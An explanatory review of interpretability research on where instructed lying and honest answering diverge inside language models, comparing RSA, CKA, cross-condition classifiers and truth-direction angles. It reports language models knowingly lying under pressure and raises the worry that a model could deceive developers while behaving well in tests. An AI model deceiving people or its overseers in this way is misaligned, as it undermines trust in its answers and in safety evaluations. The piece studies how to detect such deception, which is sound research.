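# Where honest and deceptive processing part ways inside language models

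## What does it mean for honest and deceptive processing to part ways?

A large language model can answer the same question truthfully under one instruction and falsely under another. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes, do not change, so the difference between the answers must arise during the computation between the prompt and the reply. In open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record that computation step by step, compare an honest run with a lying one, and look for the step where they begin to differ. This work is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal activity.

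Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety, because a model that deceived its developers on purpose might behave perfectly during tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a reliable way to detect deceptive intent without behavioural evidence would be valuable, but that nobody yet has the clearly labelled examples of deception needed to test such a method. Most of the evidence so far comes from a much simpler setting, in which models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answer true-or-false questions after being told to be honest or to lie.

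### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this design as the standard one behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) looked for the source of lies the model was instructed to tell in Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers and vectors with 8,192 entries each.

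Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network. Both take the vectors as input, compute something from them, and add the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a token's running vector its residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added. The paper treats the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A later layer can use only what earlier layers have left there, which persists unless some layer cancels it.

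*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that a feed-forward network processes each token position separately, while an attention head draws on the current position and all earlier ones. Information can therefore move between tokens only through the heads, and only from earlier text to later text.

An experimenter instructs a model to answer truthfully or to lie, for example with the phrases "in a truthful manner" and "in a lying manner", which Campbell and colleagues used. The experimenter then asks whether a statement such as "Tokyo is in Japan" is true or false, and fills in the start of the model's reply, "The statement is". The model only has to supply the next token, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Campbell and colleagues found that without the pre-filled words, Llama-2-70b-chat leaned heavily towards "False" under lying instructions, because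 it put filler words before "True" more often than before "False".

The statement's tokens are the same in the honest and lying runs, and so are their vectors entering the first layer. The difference enters through attention when a head at "Japan" draws on the word "lying" earlier in the prompt, after which the residual stream at "Japan" differs between the runs. (If the instruction came after the statement, the vectors over the statement would be identical at every layer, because heads can't draw on later tokens.) At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the stream starts out the same because the last token is the same, and ends up different because the answers are different. Since the runs must diverge somewhere, finding a divergence is not a discovery, and the open questions are where it occurs and what it consists of.

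Where honest and deceptive processing part ways also depends on which token one examines. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2-13B two labelled examples, the first being "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", followed by an unlabelled claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true, and copied residual stream vectors from that run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. This pushed the answer towards "TRUE" when the vectors came from the city name, the end of the sentence (including its full stop), or the last token before the answer. The vectors at the city name probably encode the city, and those at the last token encode the prediction. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the vectors at the end of the sentence encode whether the whole statement is true. Two researchers, one recording at the full stop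 and the other at the last token, may therefore find different layers for what looks like the same event.

### Wrong answers and lies

A language model can give a false answer without lying. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, calls a system truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. It follows that when a system states something false, it either believes the falsehood or is stating something it does not believe, and the text is the same in both cases. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes the same distinction between hallucinations, which are unintentional falsehoods, and lies, which a model generates knowingly for some further objective.

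All of this assumes that one can tell what a model believes, and there is no settled way to do so. *Truthful AI* leaves it unclear whether the models of its day had beliefs at all. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives under no pressure to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure and counts a lie whenever its statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

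Experiments on lying need the same precaution. If researchers simply collected false answers, they would get a mixture of lies and ordinary mistakes, and any internal difference from the honest condition might come from the mistakes. A model that has no idea whether a statement is true cannot knowingly answer falsely. Campbell and colleagues therefore gave a smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, an existing set of true and false statements on six topics, from cities to chemical elements, and prompted it to answer truthfully. They kept only the statements it answered correctly with a probability above 0.85.

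This filter is only a proxy, because it tests a different model from the one under study, and it lets through some statements that the studied model gets wrong. On the surviving statements about chemical elements, Llama-2-70b-chat was right only about 65% of the time under one honest prompt, and 89% of the time when only the opening of its reply was changed. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge in the model under study. For a comparison with hallucination, it samples ten answers to each question and counts the question as known if at least eight are right and as unknown if at least eight are wrong. With either kind of filter, the results hold for facts the model knows well and may not carry over to facts it knows less well.

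A model's answers can also be used to check whether it knows the truth when it lies. On a balanced set of true and false statements, a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 50%, however it chooses its answers. Campbell and colleagues' best lying prompts often brought Llama-2-70b-chat below 5%. A model cannot get 95% of such questions wrong without information about which answers are right, so it must be estimating the truth and then reversing it. Campbell and colleagues also report accuracy on true and false statements separately, since a model that replied "False" to everything would look like a perfect liar on the true statements alone. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but *Interpretability of LLM Deception* describes a protocol that got 20 chat models, some as small as 1.5 billion parameters, to lie knowingly.

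Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "lying". Ren and colleagues require an intention that the listener accept the false statement, and they exclude obviously fictional requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, from their benchmark. A user who has just asked for false answers will not believe them. Smith and colleagues therefore find it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character has deceptive intent or is only following instructions. The term "instructed lying" avoids the question of intent. It means false answers that a model gives because the prompt asks for them, about facts that it gets right when the prompt asks for honesty. "Uninstructed lying" means false or misleading answers that a model gives without such a request, because of a goal, an incentive or a trained habit. Most measurements are of instructed lying,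 although safety researchers worry about the uninstructed kind.

Smith and colleagues raise a second objection, which bears directly on the geometry. They show cases where a prompt appears to change what the model believes, so its false answer is better described as honest. If an instruction to lie worked this way, the honest and deceptive runs would diverge while the model was still working out whether Tokyo is in Japan. They would diverge later if the model first estimated the truth and then reversed it. Filtering by honest answers cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it tests the model only in the honest condition, where its beliefs are not in doubt.

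### Two instructions, two kinds of statement

The standard experiment combines each of two instructions, to answer honestly or to lie, with true and false statements, which gives four combinations. The prescribed answer is the truth in the honest condition and its opposite in the lying condition.

| Instruction | Statement | Is the statement true? | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | "True" |
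| Honest | Tokyo is in Poland | No | "False" |
| Lying | Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | "False" |
| Lying | Tokyo is in Poland | No | "True" |

The instruction, the truth of the statement, and the upcoming answer vary from row to row. Any two of these determine the third, but none of them alone predicts another. For example, half of the true statements call for the answer "True" and half for "False", and the false statements are split the same way.

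A little algebra makes clear what a researcher can hope to see. Let *c* be +1 for the honest instruction and −1 for the lying one, and let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The prescribed answer is then the product *ct*, with +1 standing for "True". Now pick a layer and a token position, and average the activations within each of the four combinations. One can always write these four averages in the form

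average(*c*, *t*) = **m** + *c***u** + *t***v** + *ct***w**

where **m** is the overall mean, **u** reflects the instruction, **v** the truth of the statement and **w** the coming answer. The truth direction, which is the vector from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones within one condition, works out as 2(**v** + **w**) in the honest condition and 2(**v** − **w**) in the lying condition. The instruction drops out of both. It appears in the context direction instead, the vector from the average of the honest condition to the average of the lying condition, which is −2**u**.

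If a layer carries information about the truth of the statement but none yet about the answer, **w** is zero and the two truth directions coincide, even if **u** is large and the honest and lying activations are far apart. If the layer carries information only about the answer, **v** is zero and the truth directions are opposite. They are perpendicular when **v** and **w** are equally long. If information about the answer grew from layer to layer while information about the truth shrank, and neither **v** nor **w** changed direction, we would therefore measure a gradual turn of one truth direction away from the other, which Yang and colleagues call rotation.

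Each of the three vectors can have its own onset layer, the first layer at which a stated measure detects it by a stated criterion. The question of where honest and lying runs diverge therefore has up to three answers: the layer where the instruction becomes detectable, the layer where true and false statements separate, and the layer where the coming answer becomes detectable. Strictly speaking, the separation of true and false statements does not distinguish lying from honesty, but before it there is nothing to lie about. The coming answer depends on both the instruction and the truth, so information about both must be available somewhere in the model before the answer can be. No similar constraint determines whether the instruction or the truth becomes detectable first.

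The design needs both conditions because in the honest condition a statement is true exactly when the prescribed answer is "True", so no analysis of honest runs alone can tell the two apart. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game around this problem. The prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. For every trial, Jayabahu records the secret bit, the prescribed answer, the letter that encodes this answer, and the answer the model gives. The letter code changes at random from trial to trial, so the letter is independent of the answer it stands for. In ordinary true-or-false experiments, the answer and the word "True" always go together, so **w** may reflect a decision about what to assert or merely the token about to appear. Campbell and colleagues left this question open for the reversal they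 observed in their own model, which they thought might concern truth, intent or answer tokens.

The prescribed answer and the answer given differ only when the model fails to do as the prompt asks. Yang and colleagues discard these failures in their main analysis, so the two answers match in every remaining trial. Elsewhere they keep the failures. Failed lies, where the prompt asked for a lie but the model told the truth, resemble successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying prompts, but they resemble honest answers along the direction that separates successful from failed lies. The model can therefore carry an internal trace of the instruction to lie even when it answers truthfully.

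### Where the question came from

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers, addressed the general form of this question. They proposed that people who study neural networks adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system does, the algorithmic or representational level covers the steps and format it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, a cash register adds numbers (computational) by using decimal digits and carrying from one column to the next (algorithmic), and its parts may be gears or chips (implementation).

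Deception was their worked example. At the computational level, one asks what counts as lying for an AI system and which features of the input and internal state determine whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, one asks how a model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce the output. At the implementation level, one asks which layers, units and attention heads carry out this processing. He and his colleagues thought that most interpretability research had focused on implementation and too little on the computational level, which is perhaps the primary one.

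Near the end of the paper, they return to the example and recommend testing which layers of a model have representational spaces that systematically separate deception from honesty. They also want to know whether all cases of deception use one algorithm or several. They contributed the framework but ran no such test themselves, and Campbell and colleagues had already published a search through the layers of Llama 2 the year before. Brain research gives a reason for caution, because neuroscientists have found regions of the prefrontal cortex that become active when people deceive but still debate whether those regions help to cause the deception. In a language model, researchers can at least intervene on any part.

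Researchers mainly use three techniques. In probing, they train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one layer. If the classifier succeeds on new statements, that layer contains information that correlates with the label, though later layers may not use it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another, for example an honest one in place of a lying one, to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the replacement was sufficient to change the answer. This does not make it necessary, as He and colleagues point out, because the model might reach the same answer by another route.

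Similarity analysis compares how the activations for many statements are arranged relative to one another in the honest and lying conditions. It can show that the arrangement differs at a given layer, but not what caused the difference or whether the model's answer depends on it.

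## How do neuroscientists compare the geometry of two conditions?

Neuroscientists often want to know whether two brains, or a brain and a computer model, represent the same stimuli in the same way. They can't compare activity neuron by neuron, because the neurons in one system have no known counterparts in the other. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed measuring how far apart the stimuli's activity patterns are within each system, then comparing those distances between systems.

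Honest and lying runs of one language model share the same coordinates. For example, the 512th entry of the residual stream at layer 20 is the same entry in both runs, so a researcher can subtract one run's value from the other's. Some of the neuroscientists' methods use this correspondence and others discard it, which largely determines what each method can detect.

### Representational similarity analysis

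Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a set of stimuli and a recording of the activity each one evokes. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of activity patterns and arranges the distances in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Showing the same stimuli to a second system gives a second matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair of stimuli once. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 pairs, but these are far from independent, since each stimulus appears in 99 of them. Researchers therefore usually test the score by shuffling the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the original.

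Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that RSA can also compare stages of processing within a single brain or model. For a language model, the stimuli are statements, and layers replace brain regions. The researcher picks a token position, such as the full stop, and builds two matrices for each layer, one from the honest runs and one from the lying runs. Correlating the two at each layer of Llama-2-70b-chat would give 80 scores, and a drop would mark a layer where the statements are arranged differently in the two conditions.

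The importance of a drop in score depends on the highest score possible. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of a brain region would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score given that noise, usually based on how well the matrices of different participants agree. A common method correlates each participant's matrix with the average of the others, which gives a slightly low estimate, and then with the average of all participants, which gives a slightly high one. A score of 0.3 is excellent if the ceiling is 0.35 but poor if it is 0.9. *Reconstructing feedback representations in the ventral visual pathway* estimated separate ceilings for two visual areas and normalized the scores by them, because the areas differed in noise.

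A language model produces the same activations every time it reads the same prompt, apart from rounding errors, so it has no noise of this kind. A useful equivalent is how much the matrix changes when nothing important about the prompt has changed. A researcher could measure this by wording the honest instruction in two ways and correlating the resulting matrices. If they correlate at only 0.90, a correlation of 0.88 between the honest and lying matrices is hardly evidence that lying changes the geometry. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a baseline for a different similarity score, which averaged 0.997 between halves of the data under identical prompts. That baseline involves no change of wording, so a score below it could result from either lying or a harmless rephrasing.

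An RSA score is also a poor guide to behaviour. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted steps in the written reasoning of three language models and compared the activations before and after. On a logic task, the score for Gemma-2-9B was only 0.254, so the corruption had rearranged its activations considerably, yet the model became more confident of the correct answer.

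### Centered kernel alignment

The other widely used similarity score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), came from machine learning, and neuroscientists now use it too. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2012 paper by Cortes and colleagues and cites Kornblith and colleagues (2019) for its use on the hidden layers of neural networks.

Put the honest activations for *n* statements into a table **X**, with one row per statement and one column per entry of the residual stream. Put the lying activations into a table **Y**, with the statements in the same order. Subtract from every column its own average, so that each column sums to zero. The linear version of CKA is then

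CKA = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ · ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The product **Y**ᵀ**X** has one number for each pairing of a lying column with an honest column, and this number is far from zero when the two columns rise and fall together over the statements, or when one rises as the other falls. The numerator squares these numbers and adds them up. The denominator scales the result so that two identical tables score 1.

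Because of the squaring and adding, the score does not depend on which columns vary together or in which direction. Rotating or reflecting all the activations of one condition, or multiplying them by a constant, does not change CKA. Subtracting the column averages also removes any constant difference between the conditions. CKA is closely related to RSA. It can also be computed from two *n*-by-*n* tables of similarities between statements, and Xiong and colleagues explain that such a table, once centred, is equivalent to a dissimilarity matrix of squared Euclidean (straight-line) distances.

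CKA responds weakly to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that when the activations are perturbed slightly, the first-order effects on CKA's numerator and denominator cancel, so the drop in CKA grows with the square of the perturbation. A probe might therefore detect a small but consistent effect of the instruction at a layer where CKA still rounds to 1.00. The two methods would then give different onset layers for the same event without either being wrong.

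### A reversal that leaves both scores at 1

Suppose that a layer has only three dimensions, and that a model reads two true and two false statements under each instruction.

| Statement | Honest activation | Lying activation |
|---|---|---|
| First true | (2, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 3) |
| Second true | (2, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, 3) |
| First false | (−2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Second false | (−2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 3) |

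Lying reverses the sign of the first coordinate and sets the third to 3. The second coordinate stands for something unrelated to truth, such as the topic.

In the honest condition, the two true statements are 2 apart, as are the two false ones. A true and a false statement are 4 apart if they share a topic and √20, or about 4.47, if they don't. All six distances are the same in the lying condition, so the dissimilarity matrices are identical and RSA equals 1. For CKA, subtracting the column averages turns the third column into zeros in both tables. **X**ᵀ**X** and **Y**ᵀ**Y** then both have 16, 4 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while **Y**ᵀ**X** has −16, 4 and 0 on the diagonal. Squaring the entries removes the minus sign, so CKA is (256 + 16) / 272 = 1.

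Nevertheless, the truth direction reverses, from (4, 0, 0) in the honest condition to (−4, 0, 0) in the lying one, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1. A classifier trained on the honest runs to call a statement true when its first coordinate is positive would get every honest case right and every lying case wrong.

At this layer, the four-way averages from the standard experiment give an instruction component **u** of (0, 0, −1.5), a truth component **v** of zero, and an answer component **w** of (2, 0, 0). The first coordinate is positive exactly when the prescribed answer is "True", so the layer encodes the answer but does not separately encode the truth.

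The RSA score also depends on how distance is defined. Ye and colleagues, like many neuroscientists, define the distance between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation, and then compare the rankings of the distances. In the example, this method gives an RSA score of about 0.72 instead of 1. The drop comes from adding the 3, because this constant shift changes how strongly the lying patterns correlate with one another. The score is also about 0.72 if lying adds the 3 and reverses nothing. Subtracting each condition's average first brings the score back to 1. A drop in correlation-based RSA between honest and lying runs may therefore mean only that the model has encoded which instruction it was given.

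### Training in one condition and testing in another

A classifier trained in one condition and tested in the other keeps the correspondence between individual entries, so it can detect the reversal. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this kind of test into a general measure of how a brain area stores a variable. On each trial, their monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action and the reward for each image depended on which of two contexts was in effect. The context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to infer it from experience. A language model tested under two instructions is in a similar position, except that its prompt states the context.

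A classifier is usually trained on some trials from every condition and tested on other trials from the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues instead tested it on whole conditions left out of training. For example, they would train a classifier to tell the two contexts apart using only rewarded trials, then test it on unrewarded ones. They call the average score over all such splits cross-condition generalization performance. If it is well above what randomly placed conditions would give, they say the brain area represents the variable in an abstract format.

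The two tests can give very different results. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just after the image appeared, an ordinary classifier could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance was at chance, so a rule learned on some images did not carry over to others. Before the image appeared, cross-condition performance for context was lower on trials where the monkey went on to make a mistake, by 0.065 to 0.107 depending on the area, while ordinary decoding showed no significant difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the arrangement of the information mattered for behaviour in a way that its presence alone did not.

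The experiment with two instructions and two kinds of statement allows two obvious tests of this sort. One can train a classifier to separate true from false statements in honest runs and test it on lying runs, which is called a transfer test. One can also train a classifier to recognize the lying instruction on true statements only and test it on false ones. If it fails there, it has learned something specific to lying about true statements, perhaps the answer "False".

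The four combinations can be split into two pairs in three ways: by instruction, by truth or by prescribed answer. Bernardi and colleagues show that if the four averages lie at the corners of a square, a linear classifier can make two of these splits but not the third, which groups diagonally opposite corners. If the sides of the square correspond to instruction and truth, the diagonal split is the one by prescribed answer. A linear probe can therefore separate the four averages by prescribed answer only if they depart from this arrangement, which means that **w** is nonzero in the earlier notation.

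We can use the same notation to predict the result of a transfer test. If the classifier uses the honest truth direction, which is proportional to **v** + **w**, then the gap between true and false statements along this direction in the lying condition is proportional to |**v**|² − |**w**|². The classifier therefore does better than chance if the truth component is longer than the answer component, and worse than chance if it is shorter. A score near 0% means that the classifier's direction still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. A score near 50% could mean that the layer has lost all information about the statement, or that it encodes the truth and the coming answer equally strongly.

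Scores below chance occur in brain data. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a classifier trained on hippocampal activity to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing, and 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen. Both were far from the scores obtained with shuffled labels, and the researchers interpret the 0.32 as a sign of an inverted code.

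Accuracy depends on the classifier's threshold, which wasn't a problem in the sign-flip example but can be in others. If lying had added 5 to the first coordinate and reversed nothing, the true statements would have been at 7 and the false ones at 3. The honest-trained classifier would have called all of them true and scored 50%, although the two kinds of statement were as well separated as before. For this reason, King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score from the classifier than a randomly chosen false one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. It would be 1 if lying added 5, and it is 0 in the sign-flip example.

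### From moments in time to layers

King and Dehaene mainly proposed testing classifiers across time. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record brain activity in fine time steps from sensors at or near the scalp. A researcher can train a classifier on the activity at one moment, test it at every moment, and then repeat the process with a classifier trained at each other moment. The results form a square table with a row for each training time and a column for each test time.

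In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that was either the same or different. From about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, classifiers could tell which it was, but each worked only close to the time it was trained on. High scores therefore lay along the diagonal of the table, which indicates a succession of different activity patterns. The later response to a rare melody instead gave a square block of high scores, because one pattern persisted. The whole table is needed because, in King and Dehaene's simulations, a persistent pattern, a chain of patterns and a pattern that vanishes and returns can all produce the same curve if each classifier is tested only at the time it was trained on.

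Some tables contain patches where classifiers do worse than chance. In one study of vision, a classifier trained to read an image's position just after the image appeared made systematically wrong predictions when the image disappeared, as if the pattern had returned with its sign reversed. King and Dehaene listed the cause of such reversals as an open question.

King and Dehaene also proposed training the classifiers in one condition and testing them in another. If the second condition went through the same steps more quickly, the high scores would move off the diagonal. A skipped or added step would change the pattern of scores in a different way. Researchers had rarely tried this at the time.

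For a language model, researchers would train a truth classifier at each layer of the honest runs and test it at each layer of the lying runs. With 80 layers, this takes 80 classifiers and gives 6,400 scores. If the model first estimates the truth and then reverses it, classifiers should score above chance on the earlier lying layers and below chance on the later ones. If the instruction changes what the model takes to be true, scores should be below chance from the first layer where truth is readable. If lying only delays the computation, each classifier should work best on lying activations from a somewhat deeper layer than the one it was trained on. The second pattern would also appear if the truth became readable only together with the answer, so the scores can narrow down the explanations but can't establish which is right.

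The analogy between layers and moments is limited because information in the residual stream persists by default, whereas a pattern in the brain usually needs continuing activity to sustain it. In a transformer, a square block may therefore mean only that nothing has removed the information. A diagonal is the more surprising result, since it means that later layers have changed how the information is encoded.

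King and Dehaene warn that classifiers usually transfer better from clean data to noisy data than the reverse. A classifier trained on honest runs may therefore do well on lying runs, while one trained on lying runs does badly on honest runs, just because the truth signal is stronger in the honest runs. The classifier must also be tested on statements it wasn't trained on, even when the layer and condition differ. For example, a statement used for training at layer 10 of the honest runs can't be used for testing at layer 30 of the lying runs, because much of the information that identifies the statement will be the same in both places.

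### The angle between coding directions

A more direct approach is to measure the angle between the two conditions' truth directions. Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score similarly compares the directions that separate two values of a variable in different sets of conditions. When these directions are parallel, cross-condition performance is usually good.

The neuroscientists Libby and Buschman found an angle close to 90 degrees in a sensory area of the brain. Activity for what an animal was currently sensing was perpendicular to activity for its memory of a recent stimulus, which would keep new sensations from overwriting the memory. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021) explains the mechanism. Some neurons were "stable", responding in the same way to a stimulus and to the memory of it, while "switching" neurons reversed their responses.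 Libby and Buschman's models suggested that this combination takes fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

Stable and switching neurons correspond neatly to the truth component **v**, which keeps its sign under the lying instruction, and the answer component **w**, which reverses. When the two components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine of the angle between the truth directions is

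(|**v**|² − |**w**|²) / (|**v**|² + |**w**|²)

If the truth and answer components are equally long, the angle is 90 degrees, like the one Libby and Buschman found. If the answer component is twice as long as the truth component, the cosine is −0.6, which is an angle of about 127 degrees.

Some papers use "rotated" more loosely. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* applies it to a code in which the pattern for the preceding event of a story is anticorrelated with the pattern for the current one. That is closer to a reversal than to a right angle, so readers should check the reported numbers before comparing rotations across studies.

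Sampling error also affects cosines. Suppose the truth direction is the same in both conditions, but each estimate of it includes an independent random error equal in length to the true direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two errors will be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so the measured cosine will be about 0.5, as if the direction had turned by 60 degrees. Using the same statements in both conditions creates the opposite problem, because quirks of those statements enter both estimates and pull the cosine towards 1. Researchers can guard against both problems by estimating the honest and lying directions from different statements, then comparing their cosine with the cosine between two honest directions that were also estimated from different statements.

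### Which changes can each measure detect?

RSA can detect the reversal in the sign-flip example if one puts the honest and lying activations into a single dissimilarity matrix. Of the 28 distances between the eight points, six are within the honest condition, six are within the lying condition, and 16 are between the two. Ordinary RSA uses only the 12 distances within conditions, which the reversal doesn't change.

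The other 16 are not. The first true statement is at (2, 1, 0) in the honest condition. It is 5 away from its own lying version at (−2, 1, 3), but only 3 away from the lying version of the false statement on the same topic, at (2, 1, 3). If lying had added the constant shift without reversing anything, these two distances would be swapped.

A large shift can hide this pattern. If the third coordinate were 30 under lying, the two distances would be about 30.3 and 30, a difference of less than 1%. Their squares would still differ by 16, so one can use squared distances instead. One can also record the length of the shift and then subtract each condition's average, which leaves distances of 4 and 0.

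RSA and CKA work better when lying changes the structure within a condition. Suppose lying halves the first coordinate instead of reversing it, so true and false statements move closer together but the distance between topics stays the same. The cosine between the truth directions is still 1, and the classifier trained on the honest condition still gets everything right. But RSA, comparing the ranks of Euclidean distances, falls to 0.87, and CKA falls to 0.86.

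| Measure | Constant shift | Reversal of the truth direction | Changed distances within a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | No | No | Yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| CKA | No | No | Yes |
| Length of the context direction | Yes | No | No |
| Honest-trained truth classifier, tested on lies | Accuracy sometimes, AUC no | Yes | Only if the truth direction turns |
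| Cosine between truth directions | No | Yes | Only if the truth direction turns |
| Joint dissimilarity matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RSA and CKA are therefore poor tools for answering the question people most often ask about lying, which is whether the model reverses its representation of truth. Both could give high scores at every layer even if the reversal were complete at every layer. All three kinds of change affect the joint matrix, but telling which has occurred requires examining particular groups of distances or comparing the matrix with the one each explanation predicts. Separate measurements of the context direction, the cosine and the within-condition distances are easier to interpret.

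### Few statements and many dimensions

The ordinary version of CKA is also too high when there are few stimuli and many dimensions. If the honest and lying activations were unrelated random noise in a high-dimensional space, each statement's vector would be very similar to itself and nearly perpendicular to all the others. Both tables of similarities would then resemble each other, because they would have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues identify these comparisons of a stimulus with itself as one source of the upward bias in the quantities used to calculate CKA.

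For normally distributed noise with *p* independent dimensions and *n* statements, ordinary CKA is about *p* / (*p* + *n*). With 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-70b-chat, and 200 statements, this is 0.98. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 74,000 statements. Real activations are much less spread out than random noise, so the bias is usually smaller. However, the spread may differ between layers, so CKA could rise or fall across layers even if the true similarity between honesty and lying stayed the same.

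Debiased CKA removes self-comparisons by setting the diagonal of each similarity table to zero. It then centres the remaining entries with a modified formula and takes the cosine between the two tables. The result can range from −1 to 1, and unrelated data should score around 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested biased and debiased CKA on random data, and only debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity. They note that brain recordings can come close to random data when a sensor is loose or a person moves their head.

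Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared ordinary and debiased CKA on a language model. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, averaged its activations over the words it generated, and measured how well the result matched a vision model's activations for the images themselves. They then added random noise to the averaged activations 100 times, and repeated the test after shuffling which caption went with which image. Ordinary CKA rose when they added noise or shuffled the pairs, although neither can create a real match. Debiased CKA was higher for the clean activations than for the noisy copies when the pairs were correct, but not when they were shuffled.

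The ordinary CKA score rises with noise, and is high for random data, because noise makes every vector more similar to itself than to any other. An instruction to lie that made activations noisier at some layer could therefore make the honest and deceptive conditions look more alike there. Debiased CKA is safer with a few hundred statements.

Xiong and colleagues prove, however, that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, because the score is a ratio and correcting the numerator and denominator does not fully correct the ratio. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected version can give arbitrarily low scores, even for two perfectly matched systems, when researchers sample both the neurons and the stimuli. This is a serious problem for brain research, but it matters less for language models, where researchers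 can record every entry of the residual stream and only the statements are a sample.

Xiong and colleagues recommend the centered kernel distance when data are limited. It measures the distance between the two centred similarity tables, whereas CKA measures the angle between them, and its square does have an unbiased estimator. The variance of this estimator shrinks as the numbers of stimuli and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the stimuli are. The distance is zero in the sign-flip example, so it is no better than CKA at detecting a reversal. Xiong and colleagues also warn that bootstrapping, the usual way of estimating error bars by resampling the data, becomes unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. The distance may well be that small in a model's early layers, before the instruction has had much effect, so a researcher looking for the first layer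 where it exceeds zero would need another method, such as a permutation test.

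## At which layers does the geometry of lying depart from that of honesty?

In two Llama models with 32 layers each, the activations of honest and lying runs visibly separate at around layer 9. In the older model, the truth directions of the two conditions are still parallel at layer 13, perpendicular a few layers later, and opposite by about layer 19. Most of these layer numbers come from three studies, which measured different things, so the numbers are less comparable than they appear.

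### Three stages in Llama-2-7b-chat

Wannan Yang and György Buzsáki presented *Interpretability of LLM Deception* at a 2024 workshop and gave the details in a companion blog post, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*. They took scientific true-or-false statements that the model classified correctly and with high confidence, and put each one after an instruction to answer "in an honest manner" or "in a lying manner". They recorded the residual stream at the last token and plotted it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

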